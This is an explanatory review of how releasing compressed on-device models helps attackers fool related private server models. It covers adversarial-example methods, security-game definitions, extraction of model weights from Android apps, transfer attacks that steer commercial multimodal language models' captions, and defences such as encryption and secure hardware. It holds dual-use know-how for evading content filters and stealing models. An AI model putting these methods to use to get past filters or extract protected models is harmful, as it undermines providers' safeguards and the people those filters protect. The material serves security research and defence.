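# How compressed on-device models expose private server models to adversarial attack

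## Background: adversarial examples and model compression

On-device models are machine-learning models that run on a phone, laptop or camera instead of on a company's servers. Many are small versions of a larger server-side model that the same company keeps private. The server-side model answers requests over the internet, but outsiders never get its weights, the numbers a network learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. The company ships the small model to every customer, so anyone with the device can study it at leisure and use it to find inputs that fool the larger one.

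Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, described a typical case. A company trains a large classifier to recognise not-safe-for-work images and runs it on its servers to check the photos users upload to cloud storage and the videos they post to a video site. It then puts a version of the filter on phones, which saves bandwidth and protects users' privacy. Before that, someone who wanted to get a forbidden image past the server's filter could only upload it and see what happened, at the risk of a ban. Now that person has a closely related model on their phone and can test images against it without limit.

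One phone filter of this kind is the nudity detection in Google Messages, which runs entirely on the handset. Google tells users that the feature sends it none of the images it detects. More such filters may follow, since Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, that Britain will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images on children's phones.

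Firms run both a server model and a compressed version on the phone because phones have little memory and the server has no access to the data stored on them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for flagship phones at roughly 4 billion parameters (weights), even with heavy compression. A model within that limit works offline, keeps private data on the phone and reduces the provider's costs by doing some of the computation locally.

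Google's Chrome browser splits scam detection between the user's device and Google's servers. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how a suspicious web page triggers Gemini Nano, a small language model on the device, which extracts signals such as the page's apparent intent. Google's Safe Browsing servers combine those signals with other intelligence and give the final verdict. Google wanted a local model because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too briefly for a crawler to find it, and because some sites show crawlers a different page. The device and the servers do different work, so this pairing is looser than the image filter above. The five models Apple introduced in June 2026, two for devices and three for servers, are more closely related. Apple wrote that all of them shared "a common initial foundation"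 before specialising.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a rule, and the usual rule for images caps the change to each pixel value separately. Digital images store the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A cap of 8/255, which Hong and colleagues used as a standard value, allows each number to rise or fall by at most eight, about 3% of the range. Writing $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one, the rule is

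$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255,$$

where the expression on the left picks out the largest single change anywhere in the image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change increases the total. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a cap of 8/255 lets the attacker shift the total by about 4,700 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size shifts the total far less because its effects mostly cancel out. Neural networks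 are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train, and that the same attack therefore works on them.

For a neural network the attacker replaces the weights with the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is; $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full permitted size, using only the sign of each entry:

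$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on rescaled pixel values. One network misclassified 87% of the images.

A single large step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

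$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the cap allows. $\Pi$ is projection, which with a per-pixel cap means clipping any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Hong and colleagues ran ten steps of 2/255 each. Four steps in one direction are enough to reach the cap of 8/255, and the other six allow the attack to change direction.

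Mądry and colleagues also tested whether a better search would find inputs with much higher loss. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. The conjecture remains unproven, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

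### Access, surrogates and transfer

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, while one who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has black-box access. Outsiders usually have only black-box access to a server-side model.

What a black-box attacker can do depends on what the service returns for each query. Some services return scores, a probability for each class. The attacker can change the image slightly, query again, check whether the score for the correct class fell, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. Other services return only a label, such as "allowed" or "blocked". Most small changes do not affect the label, so each query gives the attacker less information, and label-only attacks often need many more queries. Even with scores,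 an attack typically takes thousands of queries for one image, and providers can make this harder with rate limits, logins and bans.

An attacker can make adversarial examples without querying the target model. The attacker uses FGSM or PGD to make them on a surrogate, another model whose weights are available, and then sends them to the target. An example transfers if it also fools the target. Goodfellow and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Szegedy and others, noted that the same adversarial example often fools networks with different designs and different training data, broadly because models trained for the same task come to respond to similar changes in the input.

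Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another only some of the time. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand attack, and it classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer and other black-box attacks. Attacks generally transfer better when the surrogate, the model used to craft them, more closely resembles the target. An attacker ordinarily has to find or train a surrogate. A company that ships an on-device model supplies one, though the attacker still has to extract usable weights from the device.

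### How the small models are made

The resemblance between the two models depends on how the company made the small one, because compression methods differ in how much of the original they preserve.

**Quantisation** keeps the network's structure and stores its numbers more coarsely. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers; 8-bit quantisation replaces each with one of 256 evenly spaced values, which cuts the model to a quarter of its size and lets the phone compute with whole numbers. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, gave the rule as

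$$r = S(q - Z),$$

where $q$ is the stored integer, $r$ the weight it represents, $S$ the spacing between neighbouring values and $Z$ the integer that stands for zero. The smallest and largest weights fix the range. Suppose the weights in one layer run from −1.00 to 1.55. The range is 2.55, the 256 values leave 255 gaps, and so $S = 0.01$ and $Z = 100$.

| Original weight | Stored integer | Weight the phone uses |
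|---|---|---|
| −1.000 | 0 | −1.00 |
| −0.618 | 38 | −0.62 |
| 0.004 | 100 | 0.00 |
| 0.237 | 124 | 0.24 |
| 1.550 | 255 | 1.55 |

Rounding moves no weight in this layer by more than 0.005. If the largest weight were an outlier of 10, though, the spacing between rounded values would grow to about 0.043, and every other weight in the layer would lose precision. Plain rounding harms small networks most, so Jacob and colleagues used quantisation-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the weights adjust to values where it does little harm. Apple used this method to compress a model of about 3 billion parameters to 2 bits per weight, according to its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

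A compressed model can give different answers from the original even when their weights are nearly identical. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) compared three image classifiers with 8-bit versions produced by quantisation-aware training. The 8-bit versions kept at least 96% of the originals' accuracy, but on 6.3% to 8.1% of the images, one version was right and the other wrong. For ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer image network, 1,510 images went from right to wrong and 925 from wrong to right, so the drop in overall accuracy reflected a net loss of only 585 images.

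**Pruning** sets the least important weights to zero, which makes the network easier to compress and, with suitable software, faster to run. Hong and colleagues removed the weights of smallest magnitude, raising the share removed in steps of five percentage points until accuracy fell by more than 4%. By then they had removed about half the weights. The remaining weights keep their values from the server-side model unless the provider retrains the network after pruning.

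A **once-for-all network** contains many smaller networks. To avoid training a new network for every kind of phone, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, first trained the largest network, then fine-tuned it in stages so that parts of it would also work alone. An engineer can cut out a smaller network by keeping only the first few layers of each block, the most important channels (the parallel feature maps within a layer), or the centre of each filter, so that a 7-by-7 grid of weights yields a 5-by-5 or 3-by-3 one after a small learned adjustment. Each layer has three possible widths and three filter sizes, and each of five blocks has two, three or four layers. That gives about $2 \times 10^{19}$ possible networks, all sharing one set of 7.7 million parameters. The engineer picks one that suits the device and ships it with no further training, so the phone carries a piece of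 the large network.

**Distillation** carries over the original's behaviour and leaves its weights behind. The provider builds a new, smaller network, the student, and trains it to reproduce the outputs of the large one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a teacher's wrong answers carry information. A good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. To make such differences large enough to learn from, they divided the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

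$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, so the last two barely affect training. At $T = 20$ the three probabilities are 42.6%, 31.6% and 25.8%. The student trains at the high temperature, usually with some weight on the true labels too, and runs at $T = 1$ after training.

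Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. Their large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained on the teacher's softened outputs. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one setting, its bias against answering "3". It had learned the digit from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. The student's architecture can also be very different from the teacher's. Hong and colleagues distilled a ResNet50 into a smaller network of the same family and into one with an unrelated design.

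**Compact architectures**, which are networks designed to be small, inherit the least from the server-side model. Engineers designed MobileNet and SqueezeNet by hand, while an automated search found the building blocks of NASNet. The provider trains such a network from scratch, often on the same data as the server-side model, and the two may have nothing else in common. Compact networks can be less accurate than the server-side model. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories of photograph, Hong and colleagues' MobileNetV2 reached 70.8% accuracy and their SqueezeNet 50.2%, against 75.3% for the ResNet50 on the server. On the easier CIFAR-10, the MobileNetV2 did as well as the ResNet50.

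## The threat defined: when does releasing a small model make the large one easier to fool?

Attackers could fool server-side image classifiers long before companies shipped small versions of them to phones. So measuring the harm a release does requires comparing an attacker who has the on-device model with the same attacker without it. Hong and colleagues set up that comparison in December 2022 as a pair of security games, which cryptographers use to define in advance what an attacker can use and what counts as a win.

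### The two games

Both games start with a server-side model that the provider has already trained and an input that it classifies correctly. The attacker wins by finding a slightly altered version of the input, within the agreed cap, that the server-side model gets wrong. In Game A the attacker can only send inputs to the server and read its answers. In Game B the attacker can do that too, and also holds the on-device model with its weights. The harm of the release, or vulnerability increase, is the difference in success:

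$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{attacker wins Game B}] - \Pr[\text{attacker wins Game A}].$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker with 500 queries per image succeeds on 30% of images in Game A and 80% in Game B. Releasing the small model has then raised the attacker's success rate by 50 percentage points.

Hong and colleagues describe the harm as a drop in the number of queries an attacker needs, while their formula measures the difference in the attacker's probability of success between the two games. The two measures usually change together, but a high query limit can hide the harm. With 100,000 queries, the attacker might win nearly every time in both games, so the difference would be close to zero even if the attacker needed only a tenth as many queries in Game B.

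Even one fact about a secret model can help an attacker. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains by knowing whether a model was trained to resist adversarial examples. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks made on undefended surrogates cut accuracy by an average of 49 points more than attacks made on the best of the defended surrogates. Choosing a surrogate that matched the target mattered less against defended models, where attacks made on even the weakest defended surrogate cut accuracy by about five points more than attacks made on undefended ones. An on-device model derived from the server model reveals much more than whether the server model is defended.

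### Why only queries to the server count

The games don't count how much the attacker uses the on-device model. Running it a million times uses some electricity and leaves no trace in the provider's logs. Queries to the server are different, because the provider sees them and can limit them or charge for them. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in their *SoK* and argued that researchers should also count the time an attack takes on the attacker's own computer. That time matters when comparing two attacks, but counting it would rarely change whether a release is judged to make the server model easier to fool, since a phone-sized model takes little computing power to run.

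Counting every query equally is a bigger distortion. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, pointed out that a filter for forbidden images hardly reacts to holiday photos, whereas each image it flags can bring a suspension closer. They proposed the cost

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

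where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that the filter flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is much larger than $c_0$. They then measured two attacks that need only labels, using an ImageNet classifier and treating the correct class as the flagged one. With a cap of 8/255, an attack called HopSkipJump typically took 3,591 queries, 1,789 of them flagged. A newer one, RayS, took 328, of which 244 were flagged.

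The attack needs only 328 queries, but someone using it to upload a forbidden image would have to survive 244 detections. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned RayS to trade flagged queries for harmless ones, which cut the flagged share by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but would still leave about a hundred detections. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, and *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) offers attacks that minimise a weighted total of the two kinds of query, whatever their relative weights. If flagged queries count for more than harmless ones, the on-device model may help an attacker more than the total number of queries suggests, because the attacker can discard every candidate that the phone's filter flags before sending anything to the server.

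### Why the server-side model stays the same

A provider could also make Game B harder by retraining the server-side model to resist attack. Hong and colleagues ruled this out by holding the server's training fixed. Otherwise, a hardened server might lose less in Game B than the old one lost in Game A, which would hide how much the release helped the attacker. Providers also have a commercial reason not to retrain the server. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers Fenaux and colleagues collected, the defended ones averaged 87.7% accuracy on ordinary images and the undefended ones 94.0%.

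If the server-side model is already very easy to fool, releasing the on-device model does little or no further harm. An attacker who wins Game A on 95% of images can gain at most five percentage points from the on-device model, and one who wins every time can gain nothing. The provider's filter fails either way, so withholding the small model would not have protected the large one.

### Measuring the harm

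The simplest use of an on-device model is a pure transfer attack, in which the attacker sends each adversarial example to the server only once. Hong and colleagues scored these attacks with the relative fooling rate (RFR):

$$\text{RFR} = \frac{\text{Acc}(f, x) - \text{Acc}(f, x'_g)}{\text{Acc}(f, x) - \text{Acc}(f, x'_f)}.$$

Here $f$ is the server-side model, $g$ is the on-device model, and Acc is the accuracy of $f$ on a set of images. The set $x$ contains the unaltered images, $x'_g$ the adversarial examples made on the on-device model, and $x'_f$ those made directly on the server-side model, which only someone with that model's weights could produce. An RFR of 0 means that the transferred examples do not lower the accuracy of $f$, and an RFR of 1 means that they lower it as much as a white-box attack does.

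In one case the on-device model was a ResNet18, an 18-layer network distilled from the server's model. PGD examples made on the ResNet18 lowered the server model's accuracy by 70 points, and examples made on the server model itself lowered it by 92. The RFR is 70/92, or about 0.76, which means an attacker with the on-device model could do roughly three quarters of the damage possible with the server model's own weights. Over five runs, the RFR for this pair of models averaged 0.70.

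Because the RFR is a ratio, it can be high even when the attacks do little damage. A well-defended server that loses 10 points of accuracy to direct attack and 8 to transferred examples has an RFR of 0.8, higher than the ResNet18 case, though it still gets most of its images right. The drop in accuracy should always be reported alongside the ratio.

When an example does not transfer, the attacker can keep adjusting it using the server's answers. For these query attacks, Hong and colleagues used the fooling rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds within a query limit, which they set at 4,000 per image. They also gave the average number of queries, which is easy to misread because their averages are consistent with counting each failure as 4,000. For example, if an attack succeeds on 80% of images after 250 queries each and fails on the rest, the average is 1,000, even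 though no image took 1,000 queries.

Hong and colleagues compared the on-device model with three baselines to judge how much of an attack's success comes from the release. The first uses the server-side model itself as the surrogate, which gives an upper bound on the attack's success. The second uses a model newly trained for the same task without the server's weights or outputs. The third uses no surrogate, so the attacker has only queries, as in Game A.

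The freshly trained model is the most important comparison for judging a release, because real attackers don't have to rely on queries alone and can download or train their own surrogate. If a fresh surrogate reached an RFR of 0.50 where the distilled ResNet18 reached 0.76, only the difference of 0.26 would be due to the release. Even this comparison may understate the release's effect. Suya and colleagues noted that attackers can usually gather plenty of somewhat similar data but are unlikely to have data like the target's private training set. Researchers who train the fresh surrogate on the same benchmark as the server-side model therefore give it an advantage that many real attackers would lack.

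### The premises of the argument

The case that a release endangers the server rests on four premises:

1. An attacker can get a usable copy of the on-device model.
2. Adversarial examples made on that copy transfer to the server-side model, or at least shorten a query attack on it.
3. Without the copy, the server-side model is costly to fool.
4. Fooling it brings the attacker something worth the effort.

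An attacker can plausibly get the small model because the provider puts the file on hardware the attacker owns. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) judged that attackers who target the model file are often more realistic than those who must control another person's inputs, though encryption and unusual file formats can hinder them. Experiments are needed to show whether attacks built on the small model also fool the large one, and how well they transfer varies with how the provider made the small model.

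The premise that servers are otherwise hard to fool has weakened most since 2022, at least for large models that describe images. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images using only five public models, so they didn't need any company to release a small version of its own model. They sent the images to commercial services to try to make them describe one picture as if it were another. In August 2026, this worked on an average of 66.7% of image pairs across five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with individual results between 55.7% and 81.2%.

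These figures are not directly comparable with Hong and colleagues'. Jia and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, twice the usual cap, and counted an attack as successful when another language model judged the two descriptions similar enough. Steering a caption is also a different task from evading a filter. Still, where public surrogates already succeed two thirds of the time, an in-house surrogate can add at most the remaining third.

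It is hard to predict which services are exposed in this way. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reported that transfer alone worked surprisingly well on OpenAI's GPT models and poorly on Anthropic's Claude models. The proposed explanation was that OpenAI's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, closely resembles the public encoders known as CLIP. Less than a year later, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 75.6% of pairs with Claude Opus 5, more than with any of the three GPT-5.6 models they tested. An unusual encoder could therefore stop protecting a provider when attacks improve.

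The last premise is also open to a fair objection, since very few criminals are known to have used gradients against a production system. The usual explanation is that they have easier options, such as trying random changes until one works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes a case where gradients were worth using. Gmail used a small classifier called Magika to decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment, and Google had published the same model with the same weights. With Google's permission, the researchers changed a few bytes of a malicious PDF so that Magika no longer recognised it as a PDF, and removed the file extension. Gmail then delivered the file. This was easier than hiding the malicious behaviour from a scanner built to detect it.

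### A perfect but expensive solution

A provider can, in principle, release an on-device model without making the server-side model easier to fool. Hong and colleagues' solution is to train the on-device model independently, without using the server-side model's weights or outputs. An outsider could have trained such a model too, so the vulnerability increase from releasing it is zero.

An attacker can still fool a server model by using a separately trained copy. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika from a different random starting point, files altered by ten bytes to fool one copy also fooled another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when they attacked the model directly. They trained their copies on 20 million files from GitHub and VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service. A well-funded attacker could do much the same, so Google would face most of this risk even if it published nothing.

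This reasoning assumes that the outsider has comparable data. Suya and colleagues observed that a public model trained on private data lets an attacker exploit that data without possessing it. Suppose a company trains its phone filter from scratch on the same private archive of banned images as its server filter. The two share no weights, but the phone filter gives attackers a surrogate that they could not have built themselves. To keep the phone filter from making the server filter any easier to fool, the provider would have to train the two separately and on separate data.

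That is expensive, because the provider has to pay for a second round of data collection and training, which compression was meant to avoid. It also gives up the accuracy that distillation can add to a small model. The practical defences try to get the same result at lower cost. For Gmail, Nasr and colleagues wanted someone holding the public model to gain "no advantage" against the private one.

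### Model theft and attacks on other phones

In model theft, also called model extraction, the attacker's goal is a copy of the model, typically made by sending a service many queries and training on the answers. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) defines a formal extraction game for models on devices, which the attacker wins by producing a surrogate that matches the original's accuracy on its task. In Games A and B, a surrogate's usefulness depends on whether its gradients point in the right direction, so one that is wrong about many ordinary images can help the attacker when a highly accurate one does not. Theft can be a step towards fooling the server, since a stolen copy makes a good surrogate, but an attacker who already has the company's on-device model can skip many of those queries.

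An attacker can also use the same file to attack other people's phones. If every handset runs an identical model, the attacker can make adversarial examples on one and expect them to work on the rest, with no need for transfer between different models. But the attacker still has to get those examples into the victim's app. Huang and colleagues called control over the inputs a strong assumption on phones, because the owner normally decides what the camera sees and which files the app opens. Someone attacking a server-side filter doesn't have this problem, because they upload the image themselves.

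## How attackers obtain a usable copy of the on-device model

The argument that a release endangers the server assumes that the attacker has a usable copy of the on-device model. Some providers publish theirs, as Google did with Magika's weights. Otherwise the attacker has to extract the model from an app. The file alone may not be enough, because FGSM and PGD need input gradients, which the software that runs models on phones usually can't compute.

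### Finding the model inside the app

Many apps ship their models unencrypted, so anyone who downloads and unpacks the app can copy them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. The study tested for encryption by measuring how random each file looked, since encrypted files resemble random bytes. The models in 602 of the apps (41%) were unencrypted. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps encrypted their models.

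Encryption often failed as well. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones and looked for the decrypted model in memory. Using a deliberately simple method, they triggered the machine learning in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of them (62%). Many developers buy their models from the same few suppliers, and 347 apps used the models recovered from those 18. Sun and colleagues warned vendors about leaks, including Google, Facebook and Tencent.

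*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) found even less encryption. Among 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play as of September 2021, it identified 1,511 with working on-device machine learning. Of the 15,435 models in those apps, 61% were ordinary readable files, 37% used a custom format that common tools could not parse, and 2% were encrypted. Sun and colleagues looked only for encryption, so they would have counted the custom formats as unprotected, although such formats make the weights harder to extract.

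Ren and colleagues got around the formats with a tool that runs an app's model without reading its weights. The tool finds the functions the app uses to run the model and calls them on any input the attacker chooses. This worked in 1,250 of the apps (83%), including 978 with encrypted or custom-format models. The attacker can query the model freely but has only black-box access.

Extracting encrypted models is still not routine. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the memory method on several real apps, but it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because some developers had written their own decryption code. Their own tool did better, succeeding with 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%). It extracted the models, altered the weights to add a watermark that proves ownership, and rebuilt the apps. Some failures came from checks that stop people rebuilding an app,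 which wouldn't stop an attacker who only wants to read the weights.

These counts cover only Android apps, and the two largest counts used apps from 2021 or earlier. They are also weak evidence of how many companies run a large and a small version of the same model. Sun and colleagues found 182 apps that used both on-device and remote models. But most of the apps with remote models used them for speech and language, while the on-device models often checked faces or identity cards, so in many of the 182 apps the two models probably did different jobs.

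### From a file to gradients

About half of recent Android apps with deep learning use TFLite, Google's format for running models on phones. Training software such as PyTorch computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and multiplies together the derivatives of all the steps. TFLite only runs the network forwards, so an attacker who has every weight in the file still cannot use it to find which change to the input would raise the loss.

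Rounding causes a separate problem, which Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) described in *Breaking TinyML*. An 8-bit model rounds its weights, which is harmless here because the weights stay constant while the attacker changes the input. But it also rounds the intermediate values it computes along the way. Using the spacing $S$ and zero point $Z$ from the earlier quantisation rule, it turns an intermediate value $a$ into

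$$q = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(a/S + Z),\ 0,\ 255\big).$$

With $S = 0.01$ and $Z = 100$, the values 0.237 and 0.239 both become 124. A small change in $a$ leaves $q$ the same, so the derivative is zero. At 0.235 the result jumps from 123 to 124, and there the derivative does not exist. Backpropagation has to multiply by this derivative:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial q}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

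If the middle factor is zero, the whole product is zero and FGSM has no sign to follow.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* that both problems are usually fixable. They extracted 244 TFLite models from Google Play apps and tried to convert them to PyTorch through ONNX, a format for exchanging models between programs. Existing tools converted 16, while their tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%). REOM turns the stored integers back into decimal weights and replaces phone-specific operations with combinations of standard ones. It replaces rounding with a division, an addition and a clip, which turns the staircase into a ramp with a usable slope. All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations for which REOM had no equivalent.

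The converted copies behaved almost exactly like the originals, with accuracy changing by at most 1.4 percentage points across nine image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues then made adversarial examples on each copy and tested them on the phone model it came from. For comparison, they fine-tuned a similar public model for the same task and used it as the surrogate. They measured the size of a change as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so the sizes below can't be compared directly with the per-pixel cap of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that PGD turned into errors.

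| Task of the phone model | Similar public model, size 1.0 | Converted copy, size 0.01 | Converted copy, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 10.2 | 89.0 | 99.7 |
| Plants | 41.4 | 72.3 | 99.9 |
| Cassava disease | 30.9 | 58.0 | 99.9 |
| Birds | 27.7 | 56.0 | 99.5 |
| Insects | 23.9 | 41.8 | 96.3 |
| Fruit | 4.0 | 2.9 | 99.6 |
| Skin cancer | 3.0 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| Plant disease | 2.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
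| Sign language | 12.4 | 0.6 | 100.0 |

Zhou and colleagues' headline result is a rise in the attack's success rate from 10.23% to 89.03%, with changes a hundred times smaller. It comes from the ImageNet row, the most favourable of the nine. For the last four models, the converted copy did worse with the tiny changes than the public model did with the large ones. With changes of equal size, the converted copy did better every time, and at size 1.0 it fooled every phone model on at least 96% of images.

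These attacks show that an attacker who has extracted a TFLite file can usually get working gradients from it. They all targeted the phone model itself, so we can't tell from them how a larger model on a server would fare.

### When the attacker can't read the weights

Some devices keep the model on a chip that outputs only a decision. Huckelberry and colleagues studied this case with microcontrollers of the kind found in doorbells and parking monitors. The attacker in their study has temporary possession of the device, feeds in images where the camera would normally connect, and sees only the output label.

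Researchers sent 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to an 8-bit classifier running on a chip, recorded its labels, and trained a surrogate on the pairs. The surrogate was an ordinary network with working gradients, either a ResNet50 or a MobileNet, pretrained on ImageNet. It matched the classifier's labels on 82.7% to 83.8% of images. Collecting the labels took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip.

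PGD examples made on the surrogate, within the usual cap of 8/255, cut the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. Against the full-precision version of the same classifier they did about as well. Yet Huckelberry and colleagues also wrote that their attack was specific to quantised hardware and underperformed on full-precision models. Their own figures for CIFAR-10 explain the apparent contradiction:

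| Attack | What the attacker sees | Accuracy lost, 8-bit (points) | Accuracy lost, full precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on surrogate | labels | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| FGSM on surrogate | labels | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| ZOO | scores | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square, per-pixel cap | scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary | labels | 81.0 | 80.6 |

The surrogate attack performed almost the same on the quantised and full-precision versions. ZOO and Square, which query the target directly and use its scores, did far better on the full-precision version. The surrogate attack is therefore weaker on full-precision models only relative to other attacks, and the figures don't support the claim that it exploits a weakness unique to quantised chips. The comparison is rough because the other attacks' results come from a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto that used different perturbation sizes. The Boundary attack beat the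 surrogate attack on both versions but needs thousands of queries per image.

The near-equal losses do not prove that attacks built on a copy of a compressed model also fool the original. Huckelberry and colleagues trained surrogates on the outputs of both versions, so the full-precision result may come from a surrogate trained directly on the full-precision model. The 50,000 images also came from the classifier's own training set, which real attackers seldom have. On a second task, deciding whether a picture contains a person, the 8-bit model lost only 10.4 points to PGD and 12.7 to FGSM.

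The same approach works on phones. In their survey of mobile AI, Huang and colleagues described an earlier attack that collected an Android app's answers, trained a substitute model on them and used the substitute to fool the original. An attacker who can run a model as Ren and colleagues did can therefore get gradients from a substitute, even if the original model's file stays unreadable.

### Encryption, obfuscation and secure hardware

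The standard objection to hiding the weights is that the phone has to use them. In *Mind Your Boundaries*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argued that encryption and obfuscation offer no protection once the weights are in the memory of a phone the attacker controls, and proposed giving each device slightly different weights instead. The objection is right in principle for plain encryption, but the failures in the *THEMIS* pilot show that unusual decryption code can still defeat a standard tool. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that stealing models from apps remained "far from trivial" for this reason. Custom code mostly just slows attackers down, and someone who wants to fool a valuable server model only has to get the weights once.

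Obfuscation scrambles the model so that someone who finds it can't easily understand it. One tool, ModelObfuscator, renames parts of the network, hides its parameters and adds decoy layers, which makes the model about 1% slower and increases its memory use by about 20%. Its developers later found that an attacker could get around it by watching the model run. Their next tool, DynaMO, cut the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.8% to 52.5%, but used 28% more memory. Huang and colleagues explained that such tools keep falling short because the scrambled model must still compute the same answers as the original, so it has to assemble the correct values somewhere while it runs.

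Developers can also turn the model into program code, so that there is no model file to find. This makes the model harder to copy, but researchers have built decompilers for such programs, including *NeuroDeX* (2025). Another defence, MMGuard, ties the model to a key derived from the app's signature, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. It added 449 milliseconds to start-up on average and worked on 37 of 43 apps. But the code that checks the key runs on the phone, where the attacker can study or change it.

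Secure hardware is a better answer to the objection about memory. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that even the phone's main operating system can't read, and a model can stay encrypted until it is inside. Sun and colleagues considered this impractical in 2020 because 54% of the apps with on-device models used the graphics chip for speed, and secure environments couldn't easily reach it. It has since become more practical. Huang and colleagues reported that TZ-LLM, a system that runs a whole language model this way, lengthened the wait for the first word by 5% to 28% and slowed the output after that by 1% to 5%. But phone makers and app developers have no widely used standard software for it.

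To save time, some designs keep only part of the work in the secure area and send disguised weights to the faster, unprotected chips. An attack called ArrowMatch recovered the private weights of language models by comparing the directions of the disguised weights with those of public models' weights. Its developers then introduced ArrowCloak, a defence that randomises the directions. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reported breaking ArrowCloak as well.

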